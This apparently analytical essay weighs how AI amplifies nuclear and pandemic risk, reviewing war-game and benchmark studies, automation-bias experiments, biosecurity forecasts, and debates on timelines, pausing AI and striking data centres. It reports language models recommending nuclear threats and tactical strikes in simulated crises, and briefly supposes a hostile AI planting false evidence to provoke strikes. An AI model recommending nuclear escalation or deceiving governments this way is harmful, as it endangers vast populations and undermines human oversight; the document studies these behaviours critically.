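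Two RAND proposals are meant to remove the motive for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. That resilience would conflict with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumour of hardened data centres could alarm a rival. Protecting data centres could prevent a war or provoke one, probably depending on whether rivals believe their own projects will stay close behind the leader's.

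This pathway gives the least support to separate work on nuclear weapons, because work on AI is the best way to block it. Inspections and agreed limits on AI research would reduce the fear that one country will suddenly pull ahead. Technical alignment research could reassure a rival that the leader won't lose control of its AI, but the rival would still fear what the leader might do with an AI that obeyed. Nuclear policy would also help partly, because a country confident that it can retaliate has less reason to fear domination.

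### Diplomacy in 2026

Nuclear diplomacy made little progress in 2026. Perry World House reports that New START expired in February without a successor, and that a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles. In March, France announced an increase in its arsenal. According to Kimball, the Trump administration promised a new era of arms control after New START expired, but by September it hadn't engaged constructively with Russia or China.

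Governments have been more willing to say that humans will control nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this pledge in 2022, and Chatham House notes that Presidents Biden and Xi later agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly backed a resolution against AI control of nuclear weapons. The resolution came from six countries, including Austria and Mexico, according to CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), and none of the six has nuclear weapons.

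In November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Perry World House says governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but haven't formally committed to forgoing them. Kimball adds that governments haven't agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another accountable.

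Even a binding promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions would cover only a small part of the danger. Humans were in charge throughout the incident with the Chinese ship, and the promise wouldn't stop anyone from tracking submarines or sabotaging data centres.

Perry World House thinks that agreements about AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements, because governments are already worried about AI. It argues that although AI changes quickly, militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay useful for years. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the United States couldn't get China to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence, but that China appeared more interested in engaging on AI. He attributed this to Chinese officials seeing a gap in capability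 that may favour the United States, so their interest might fade if China caught up.

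## Experiments and forecasts on how much AI amplifies other risks

The pathways described above show how AI could make a nuclear war more likely, but not how much more likely. To measure the joint term, researchers would need two versions of the same world, one in which governments use AI and one in which they don't. Instead, they test smaller parts of the problem: what AI models recommend in imaginary crises, how often people follow a machine's bad advice, and whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For engineered pandemics, they have also asked experts to estimate directly how much AI changes the risk.

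A donor would need a fairly precise estimate of the joint term. On Ord's figures, a joint term of 1 percentage point is enough to remove most of AI's lead over nuclear war, and over a century that is only about 1 in 10,000 a year.

### Language models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known experiment, a tournament of 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Neither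 player saw the other's choice until both had moved, and accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more severe than the player intended.

Accounts of the study differ on what happened in 95 percent of the games, and the paper supports both versions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signalling in its headline, but quotes Payne giving it for the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, in every game, and both sides did so in 95 percent (20 of 21). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games as well. The rates of tactical use for individual players are lower (86 percent for Claude, 79 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for GPT-5.2) because a game counts if either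 player uses the weapons.

The figure for tactical use may still be too high. Payne ranks the actions and counts everything from a single tactical strike upwards, but two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats to destroy cities. He doesn't say whether a game with only such a threat counts as tactical use. Players made these threats three times when no one had used a nuclear weapon, so as few as 17 games could have included an actual strike.

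No player chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. After one player took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of these an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen.

The rules help to explain this aggression. The player who took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a player who gained enough territory won the game. Both armies suffered losses, but the score did not include civilian deaths. In one scenario, the players were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons barely restrained the models. His tournament is weak evidence for this, because the rules rewarded players for ignoring the taboo.

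The effect of deadlines is more informative. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every time. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it won three quarters of them. Testing it only without deadlines would therefore have made it look like a cautious adviser. The scoring was the same in both kinds of game, though Payne concedes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

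#### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was deciding and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure to escalate. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

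In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because a game gives players many chances to use a nuclear weapon. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be

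1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

Repetition alone could turn a 2 percent rate per decision into nuclear use in nearly half the games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios and how players respond to each other's escalation. In a real crisis, the number of times leaders ask for advice may matter as much as how often the advice is dangerous.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model was the least consistent, and 78 percent of its nuclear recommendations came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. An officer who asks once could therefore get a nuclear recommendation but get a non-nuclear one on a second attempt. Asking several times would be an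 easy check, but it wouldn't catch every dangerous answer, because Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended using a nuclear weapon most often.

The country in the deciding role affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. Across all models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. The added sentences raised the share by at most 8 percentage points for any model. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries a bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Pakistan, for example, does so to deter a conventional attack.

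The benchmark doesn't compare the models' answers with human ones. If national security advisers would also recommend a nuclear threat in 15 percent of these scenarios, replacing them with a model might not change the risk. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, who had models and national security experts play the same game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. This is the right kind of comparison, but the game had no nuclear options.

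#### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a question affects a model's advice. Nine models advised a country called Alpha, which was competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model made one decision, on the last turn, and Touchent repeated each test 30 times.

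When Alpha was winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English tests and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of the English tests and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of the English tests and 13 percent of the Japanese ones when Alpha was winning. Five of the nine models launched in most tests regardless of language.

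The effect seems to come mainly from the language in which a model reasons. In tests with an English question in which Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs or the deaths of millions, although the question mentioned neither. Claude had produced the translations, which might have affected the results, but this can't explain the difference here because the English question was the same.

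Switching to Japanese had little effect on most of the models, so it isn't a dependable way for governments to make AI safe. The experiment is more useful as a warning that results depend on how a model is tested. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's tests in every language, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in the benchmark. In Payne's tournament, it went as far as tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. No single number describes how ready GPT-5.2 is to recommend nuclear weapons, and people could support either a high or a low estimate by citing only one of the experiments.

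#### What the games can say about people

Some specialists doubt that we can learn much about nuclear war from such games. Panda and Reddie (2026), who study war games, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models. Ordinary war games exist to study people, who bring their own experience, rivalries and fears to the game and can explain their decisions afterwards. Humans would still make the decisions in a nuclear crisis today, so a game between two chatbots is a poor model of one.

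Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models are aggressive because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on others believing they would use them. Their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why models with similar training data behave so differently.

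Their objection shows that Payne's 95 percent should not be treated as a forecast. It is weaker against using the experiments to study how AI and nuclear risk interact, because the behaviour of models matters if officials consult them in a crisis. In that case, researchers need data on both how the models behave and what people do with their advice.

The results will also go out of date quickly. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies with more capable ones, which may escalate more or less often. The finding that advice varies with deadlines, wording and language may hold for longer than the percentages, but researchers would have to repeat the tests to know.

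### How people use AI advice

A model that often recommends escalation adds little danger if officers ignore it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to AI in a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

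Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI had a 25 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI system, compared with 20 percent for people with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. People may therefore trust AI most when they have some familiarity with it. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

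In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI gave advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The estimates for wrong advice are more relevant to nuclear warning, where the worry is what happens after a machine makes a mistake.

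The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. Judging by the total number of rounds, this appears to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start. Still, people can do harm by ignoring a machine. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew decided otherwise and shot it down.

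The cadets' lower error rate suggests that training can weaken automation bias, but the comparison can't prove it. West Point may attract people who are already more careful, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets' error rate is also based on only 20 mistakes. And identifying pictures in a survey involves far less pressure than responding to a missile warning.

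Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI system (6.1 and 6.5 percent of the time), and they responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. This similarity matters more than the main result for estimating how much AI amplifies other risks. If officers would follow a mistaken human report just as readily, AI adds to the danger only when it makes more mistakes than people do or spreads them faster. Counting every error that involves AI as caused by AI would overstate the amplification.

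### Engineered pandemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how much AI changes the probability of an engineered pandemic. Its paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the outcome they considered as a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people.

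In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming language models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If these rates continued for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14 percent with the capabilities and 3 percent without them. The experts also estimated how much various safeguards would reduce the risk, which a donor needs to know to choose between projects.

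The rise of 1.2 percentage points a year is the closest thing this field has to a measured interaction. It doesn't give the joint term for existential catastrophe, though, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is thousands of times smaller than one that kills a tenth of humanity. To estimate that term, a donor would also need to know what fraction of these epidemics would lead to an existential catastrophe. If the higher rate lasted a century, it would produce about 1.2 extra epidemics, so existential risk would rise by 1 percentage point if the fraction were about one in 120. If it were one in 10,000, the interaction would add almost nothing to existential risk, though the extra epidemics would still be terrible.

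An experiment gives some reason to doubt that the risk has already risen that much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the nuclear games, because random assignment allows a comparison of similar people with and without AI.

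The trial and the forecast are compatible, because the experts estimated what would follow if models reached certain levels on tests, while the trial measured whether particular models helped particular people. But the trial weakens an assumption that might lie behind the forecast, that a model that does well on written tests will help a beginner in practice. It provides less evidence about people who already have laboratory skills and need help with only a few difficult steps. The lack of a statistically significant result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

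Results from stronger models are mixed. Leading models now do better than expert virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems, so part of the experts' condition may already hold. But on another written test, about laboratory procedures, one of OpenAI's later models scored 44 percent, while experts scored 54 percent. Neither test measures how much practical help a novice would get from today's models. A new trial with current models would be better evidence of that than another written exam.

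The Forecasting Research Institute also studied how the trial affected people's forecasts. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that Active Site, which ran the trial, asked the institute to collect predictions before the results were known. Forecasters also stated in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Once they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates fell within a much narrower range. It is unclear how much of this came from the result and how much from seeing others' forecasts. Still, the method connects an experiment to a probability in a way that none of the nuclear studies does.

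### From a tendency to a change in risk

For nuclear war, the experiments measure parts of a longer calculation. For a pathway in which AI gives a leader bad advice, it would be

added yearly risk = crises per year × chance that AI gives dangerous advice × extra chance that leaders act on it × chance that this leads to nuclear war

The word "extra" means over and above the chance that leaders would have done the same thing on human advice.

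The games and the benchmark provide evidence about the second factor, but their results for GPT-5.2 range from under 2 percent to 100 percent. The aircraft experiments provide evidence about the third, and the cadets' similar responses to human and AI advice are consistent with a value of zero. None of these studies measured the first or fourth factor. Since the factors multiply, the evidence is consistent both with no interaction and with one large enough to change a donor's priorities. It also covers only one pathway, leaving out others such as submarines losing the ability to hide and attacks on a rival's data centres.

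The experiments are more useful for choosing remedies. If deadlines make models more aggressive, a military can test them under deadlines before using them. If officers respond to information about a system's test performance, a warning system can display that information. Neither precaution requires knowing the size of the joint term, and both are probably easier to adopt than a new treaty.

An expert forecast could estimate the total more directly, as the biology study did for epidemics. Each forecaster would give two probabilities of nuclear war over the same period, one assuming that nuclear powers use AI in a specified way and the other that they don't. The questions would have to name the particular use, since a system that schedules maintenance is much less dangerous than one that helps judge whether an attack is under way. Forecasters would also have to estimate how likely governments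 are to adopt AI in that way. And the questions should cover several outcomes, from a single detonation to the death of a tenth of humanity, because AI might make small nuclear wars more likely without changing the chance of large ones by the same proportion.

Forecasting questions would have to separate the effects of AI from the reasons governments adopt it. Suppose half of all years are tense, with a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, and half are calm, with a 0.5 percent chance. Governments use AI in their warning systems in 80 percent of tense years and 20 percent of calm ones, and the AI has no effect on the risk. The chance of war would still be 1.7 percent in years with AI and 0.8 percent in years without it. A forecaster who correctly estimated both chances would make harmless software look as if it had doubled the risk. One solution is to ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery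 decides which governments use the system.

The same problem could affect the biology forecast, though probably less. A world in which language models match top virologists by 2028 may also differ in other ways, such as having better laboratory equipment or more people trained in biology. Some of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent could be due to those differences.

The nuclear games, benchmarks and aircraft experiments don't produce conditional forecasts of this kind, and the Metaculus question behind the 2024 extinction estimate has no condition about AI. A forecasting group could borrow the method from the biology trial. Before a study of serving officers began, the group would ask nuclear specialists how their estimates would change if the officers followed bad AI advice 4 percent of the time, or 20 percent. If their estimates would be the same either way, a funder who mainly wants to know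 the size of the risk could choose not to fund the study.

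## Whether advanced AI would settle the other risks

Forecasts that compare AI with nuclear war usually cover the same period for both, such as a year or a century. People who make the strongest case for concentrating on AI think this is a mistake. They expect superintelligence within years and think its arrival will settle everything else. It will either end humanity, or supply the means to control nuclear weapons, pathogens and the other dangers. Those dangers therefore matter only until it arrives. This timing argument has four premises:

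1. Superintelligence will arrive within a few years.
2. If it goes badly, humanity loses everything. If it goes well, it ends the other dangers.
3. The other dangers probably won't cause a catastrophe before then.
4. If one of them does, it won't much change how the arrival of superintelligence turns out.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the plainest version of the second premise, that total existential risk probably stops rising once superintelligence exists, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI can prevent all the others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,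 come close to the third premise. They think humanity could probably survive the wars and biological attacks that people might bring about using advanced AI, but not an AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently.

People can hold these views without wanting to neglect the other risks. The 2022 paper recommends work on all existential risks, partly because waiting longer for safe AI is less dangerous when there are fewer other threats.

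### Yearly and one-time risks

The argument relies on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the size of a step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes, so there is no general reason to delay or hurry it. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, and the arrival of superintelligence is mostly a step risk.

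If the yearly chance of nuclear war is h, the chance of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year. The chance of war is then about 2.5 percent over five years and 33 percent over eighty. If superintelligence ends the nuclear danger in five years, the total risk is therefore about a thirteenth of what it would be if the danger lasted eighty. But a race to build superintelligence could make war more likely, through the arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed that AI Frontiers describes. If the race triples the yearly chance to 1.5 percent, the chance of war over five years is about 7.3 percent.

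The same reasoning changes the rankings of AI and nuclear war. The table is based on the assumptions that all the AI risk in each estimate falls within the next five years and that the nuclear risk is spread evenly over the forecast period.

| Estimates | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk, whole period | Same ratio if only five years of nuclear risk count | Same ratio if a race also triples the nuclear risk |
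|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 | 2,000 | 670 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | about 5 | 84 | 28 |
| Superforecasters, death of a tenth of humanity | about 0.5 | 8 | 2.6 |

The last row shows how powerful the timing argument is. If only five years of nuclear risk count, AI is a greater risk than nuclear war even if a race triples the nuclear risk. But the superforecasters made their estimates in 2022, and anyone who now expects superintelligence within five years would presumably change both figures.

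If superintelligence won't end the nuclear danger, a comparison that stops at 2100 understates nuclear risk relative to AI risk. It includes most of a one-time risk from AI but only the first few decades of a yearly risk that could last as long as nuclear weapons do. At 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in three centuries is about 78 percent.

### How firm the short timelines are

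Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much closer in a few years. In 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reported that forecasters on the site Metaculus saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041. It also noted that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had just moved her median date for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution from 2050 to 2040. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues cited medians from 2028 to 2033 for AI that automates AI research. These milestones differ, so the dates don't measure exactly how far opinion has shifted.

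The warnings from Hubinger and Christiano in September 2026 support taking an early date seriously. But the argument depends on when AI ends the nuclear danger. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that people and organisations will be slow to change, that could come long after AI can do its own research. If negotiating and carrying out disarmament takes another ten years, the danger lasts fifteen years instead of five. At 0.5 percent a year, the chance of war over those fifteen years is 7.2 percent.

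A small doubt about timing also has a large effect. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that superintelligence will end the nuclear danger in five years, and otherwise expects the danger to last for eighty. In percentage points, the overall chance of nuclear war is

0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 33 ≈ 5.5

That is more than twice the chance for someone who is certain, and well over half of it comes from the unlikely case in which the danger lasts. For someone who is only 50 percent sure of short timelines, the chance is about 18 percent. That level of confidence therefore roughly halves the nuclear danger left to deal with, whereas certainty would divide it by thirteen.

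Short AI timelines affect which nuclear work is worth doing. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years has little reason to work on a treaty that takes fifteen to negotiate. A hotline or a rule about AI in warning systems could be working within months, in time for an AI race, when it would be most useful.

### Whether safe AI would end the nuclear danger

The claim that a safe superintelligence would remove the other risks is partly true by definition. The 2022 paper describes an aligned superintelligence as one that poses no existential risk itself and is powerful enough to eliminate the rest. But an AI can also be safe in the sense that it obeys its owner, who may be one of several nuclear powers. The others would still have their weapons. To end the danger, the owner would have to disable those weapons, build defences that make them useless, or persuade the other powers to disarm.

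Persuasion is the safest of these, and AI could help by predicting the consequences of decisions and finding terms that every side prefers to war. But governments disagree about territory and status as well as facts, and better advice won't necessarily make them want the same things.

Building defences is more dangerous. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* warns that if American AI were about to make China's weapons useless, Beijing might use them while it still could. Ending the yearly nuclear risk could therefore create a one-time nuclear risk. At the present rate, the total risk over five years is 2.5 percent. A 5 percent chance of war during the change would raise it to 7.4 percent.

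AI might also neither destroy humanity nor end the nuclear danger. Suppose that after five years it halves the yearly chance of nuclear war through better warnings and diplomacy. The chance of nuclear war over eighty years would still be about 19 percent. Someone who thinks this outcome is likely can't treat nuclear war as a problem only for the next five years.

### A war before superintelligence

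A nuclear war in the next few years could change how people build superintelligence, even if it came nowhere near killing everyone. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that war between major powers, or even just worse relations between them, would make it harder to cooperate on safety and would intensify the competition to build AI first. It adds that people in a poorer and more desperate world might be more willing to gamble on risky technology.

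War might also delay AI. The most advanced systems need thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain for those chips as concentrated, so a war that destroyed a few factories could set AI back by years. Researchers would have more time to make it safe if their work continued, but a war on that scale would probably also scatter them and end most international agreements. AI might then arrive later and in worse conditions. A smaller war that left the factories standing would probably increase the rivalry without delaying AI much.

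Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of superintelligence leading to an existential catastrophe is 10 percent without a nuclear war and 30 percent after one. A 2.5 percent chance of war then adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk from AI, and a 7.3 percent chance adds about 1.5 points. Ord's estimate implies a 0.005 percent chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe in five years. The indirect effect would be at least a hundred times as large, so preventing a nuclear war would reduce existential risk mainly by making AI safer.

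If the delay mattered more and the risk after a war were 5 percent, a 2.5 percent chance of war would subtract about an eighth of a percentage point. The chance of war could therefore raise or lower the risk, and there is little evidence for either set of numbers. Even if it lowered the risk, that would be no reason to welcome a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people. I expect rivalry to raise the risk more than delay lowers it, because rivalry can begin as soon as a crisis does, while a long delay requires a war that destroys particular factories.

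### Pausing AI

Some remedies reduce one risk but increase another. A pause in AI development gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays any help a safe superintelligence could give against nuclear war. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that could halt progress for decades. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

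If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, a twenty-year halt means a 9.5 percent chance of war before superintelligence, compared with 2.5 percent over five years. But a halt that ended the race might also lower the yearly chance. Five years of racing at 1.5 percent a year carry about the same total risk as fifteen years without a race at 0.5 percent. An agreed pause of up to fifteen years could then make nuclear war before superintelligence less likely, if the race didn't resume afterwards. Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt would reduce both geopolitical instability and the danger from misaligned AI.

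How long to delay advanced AI depends on how quickly safety improves. The guess in the 2022 paper is that a year of research lowers the existential risk from AI by about 1 percentage point. On Ord's figures, the total yearly existential risk from nature, nuclear war, environmental damage and similar sources is 0.003 percentage points, about 300 times less. If those were the only other dangers, a very long delay would be sensible. But the paper also counts one-time risks from other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, which add up to about 8 percent this century on Ord's estimates. A safe superintelligence that came first might help humanity survive them. Whoever imposed a pause on AI would need to slow those technologies too, or improve the defences against them.

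Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that gives a simple rule for when to stop waiting. Let r be the chance that superintelligence, if built now, ends in catastrophe, and let h be the yearly chance of an equally bad catastrophe from other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success, 1 − r, grows by a larger proportion each year than h. If research reduces r at a rate of 10 percent a year, the best time to stop waiting comes when

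0.1 × r ÷ (1 − r) = h

which gives

r = h ÷ (0.1 + h)

The table applies this rule to an AI risk that starts at 10 percent.

| Yearly risk from other causes | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Ord's estimate for nuclear war) | 0.01% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 7 years |
| 1.5% | 13% | none |

The AI risk and the pace of safety research are the same in every row, yet the best wait ranges from nothing to most of a lifetime. The bottom two rows use the chances of nuclear war from the earlier example, so they apply only to someone who considers any nuclear war as bad as permanently losing control of AI. Few people would think the two equally bad for humanity as a whole. But a government that expects a nuclear war to destroy its country might well treat them as equally bad, and would then take bigger risks with AI than are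 good for everyone else.

Bostrom's conclusion is much less favourable to long pauses. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it at once therefore lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. When he allows for safety research, he often finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use.

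Nuclear war contributes very little to this result. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death risk of about 2.5 percent, and a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity adds only 0.05 percentage points. Bostrom favors haste mostly because of ageing and disease, and because he deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who also counts future generations has much more reason to wait, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing, while a delay would do them little harm.

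### Risking nuclear war to stop AI

The best-known proposal to accept some nuclear risk in order to reduce AI risk came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction from AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange if that's what it takes" to make large training runs less likely.

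Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, also went further than the proposal. Two days after his article appeared, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes, even if the country that owned the data centre threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the policy announced well in advance so that no government would mistakenly think the allies were bluffing. He didn't expect anyone to adopt it.

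His position has changed little since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments must be ready to bomb unregistered data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Others at the institute have kept force as an option. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) discusses sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as ways to enforce a treaty. The deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe involves a similar trade-off, because its later steps include missile strikes on data centres.

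Whether such a strike is justified depends on both the risk from the project and the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the strike would certainly stop a dangerous project but has a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss from striking is 15 percent of humanity. If the project has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, as Yudkowsky's views roughly imply, the strike is clearly the lesser evil. If the chance is 10 percent, the strike would kill more people on average than it saves. Someone who cares only about extinction might still favour it at 10 percent, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

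A real strike might not stop the project. Critics argue that if China threatened to bomb American data centres, the United States would refuse to comply, hide the data centres and work faster. They add that a world worried enough to risk nuclear war would have other options, such as cutting off a country's chip supply or spending far more on alignment. A hostile AI might also exploit the policy by planting false evidence of a secret data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Vice argued that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other would start a war.

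Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent for striking a country outside an agreement. The attack shows that governments sometimes use force against a danger that doesn't exist yet. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case provides little evidence about striking a nuclear-armed country, the part of the proposal that matters most here.

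### Speeding AI up to escape the nuclear age

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the yearly risk, that humanity should build a superintelligence as soon as possible. They argue that if the chance of nuclear war never falls, a war is certain eventually, and that human institutions have failed to keep the chance low enough. Financial crises, climate disasters and political breakdowns all make war more likely, and nuclear weapons could turn any such war into a global catastrophe. These writers think a superintelligence, which would belong to none of the rival nations, might propose settlements that no human politician could devise.

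This is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats a world without superintelligence as safe. But its supporters have to compare the nuclear risk they avoid with the safety work they lose. If the nuclear risk is 0.5 percent a year, getting superintelligence in five years instead of ten avoids about 2.4 percentage points of it. If five more years of research would lower the risk from AI by 5 points, as the 2022 paper's guess implies, hurrying does more harm than good, even if a nuclear war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe.

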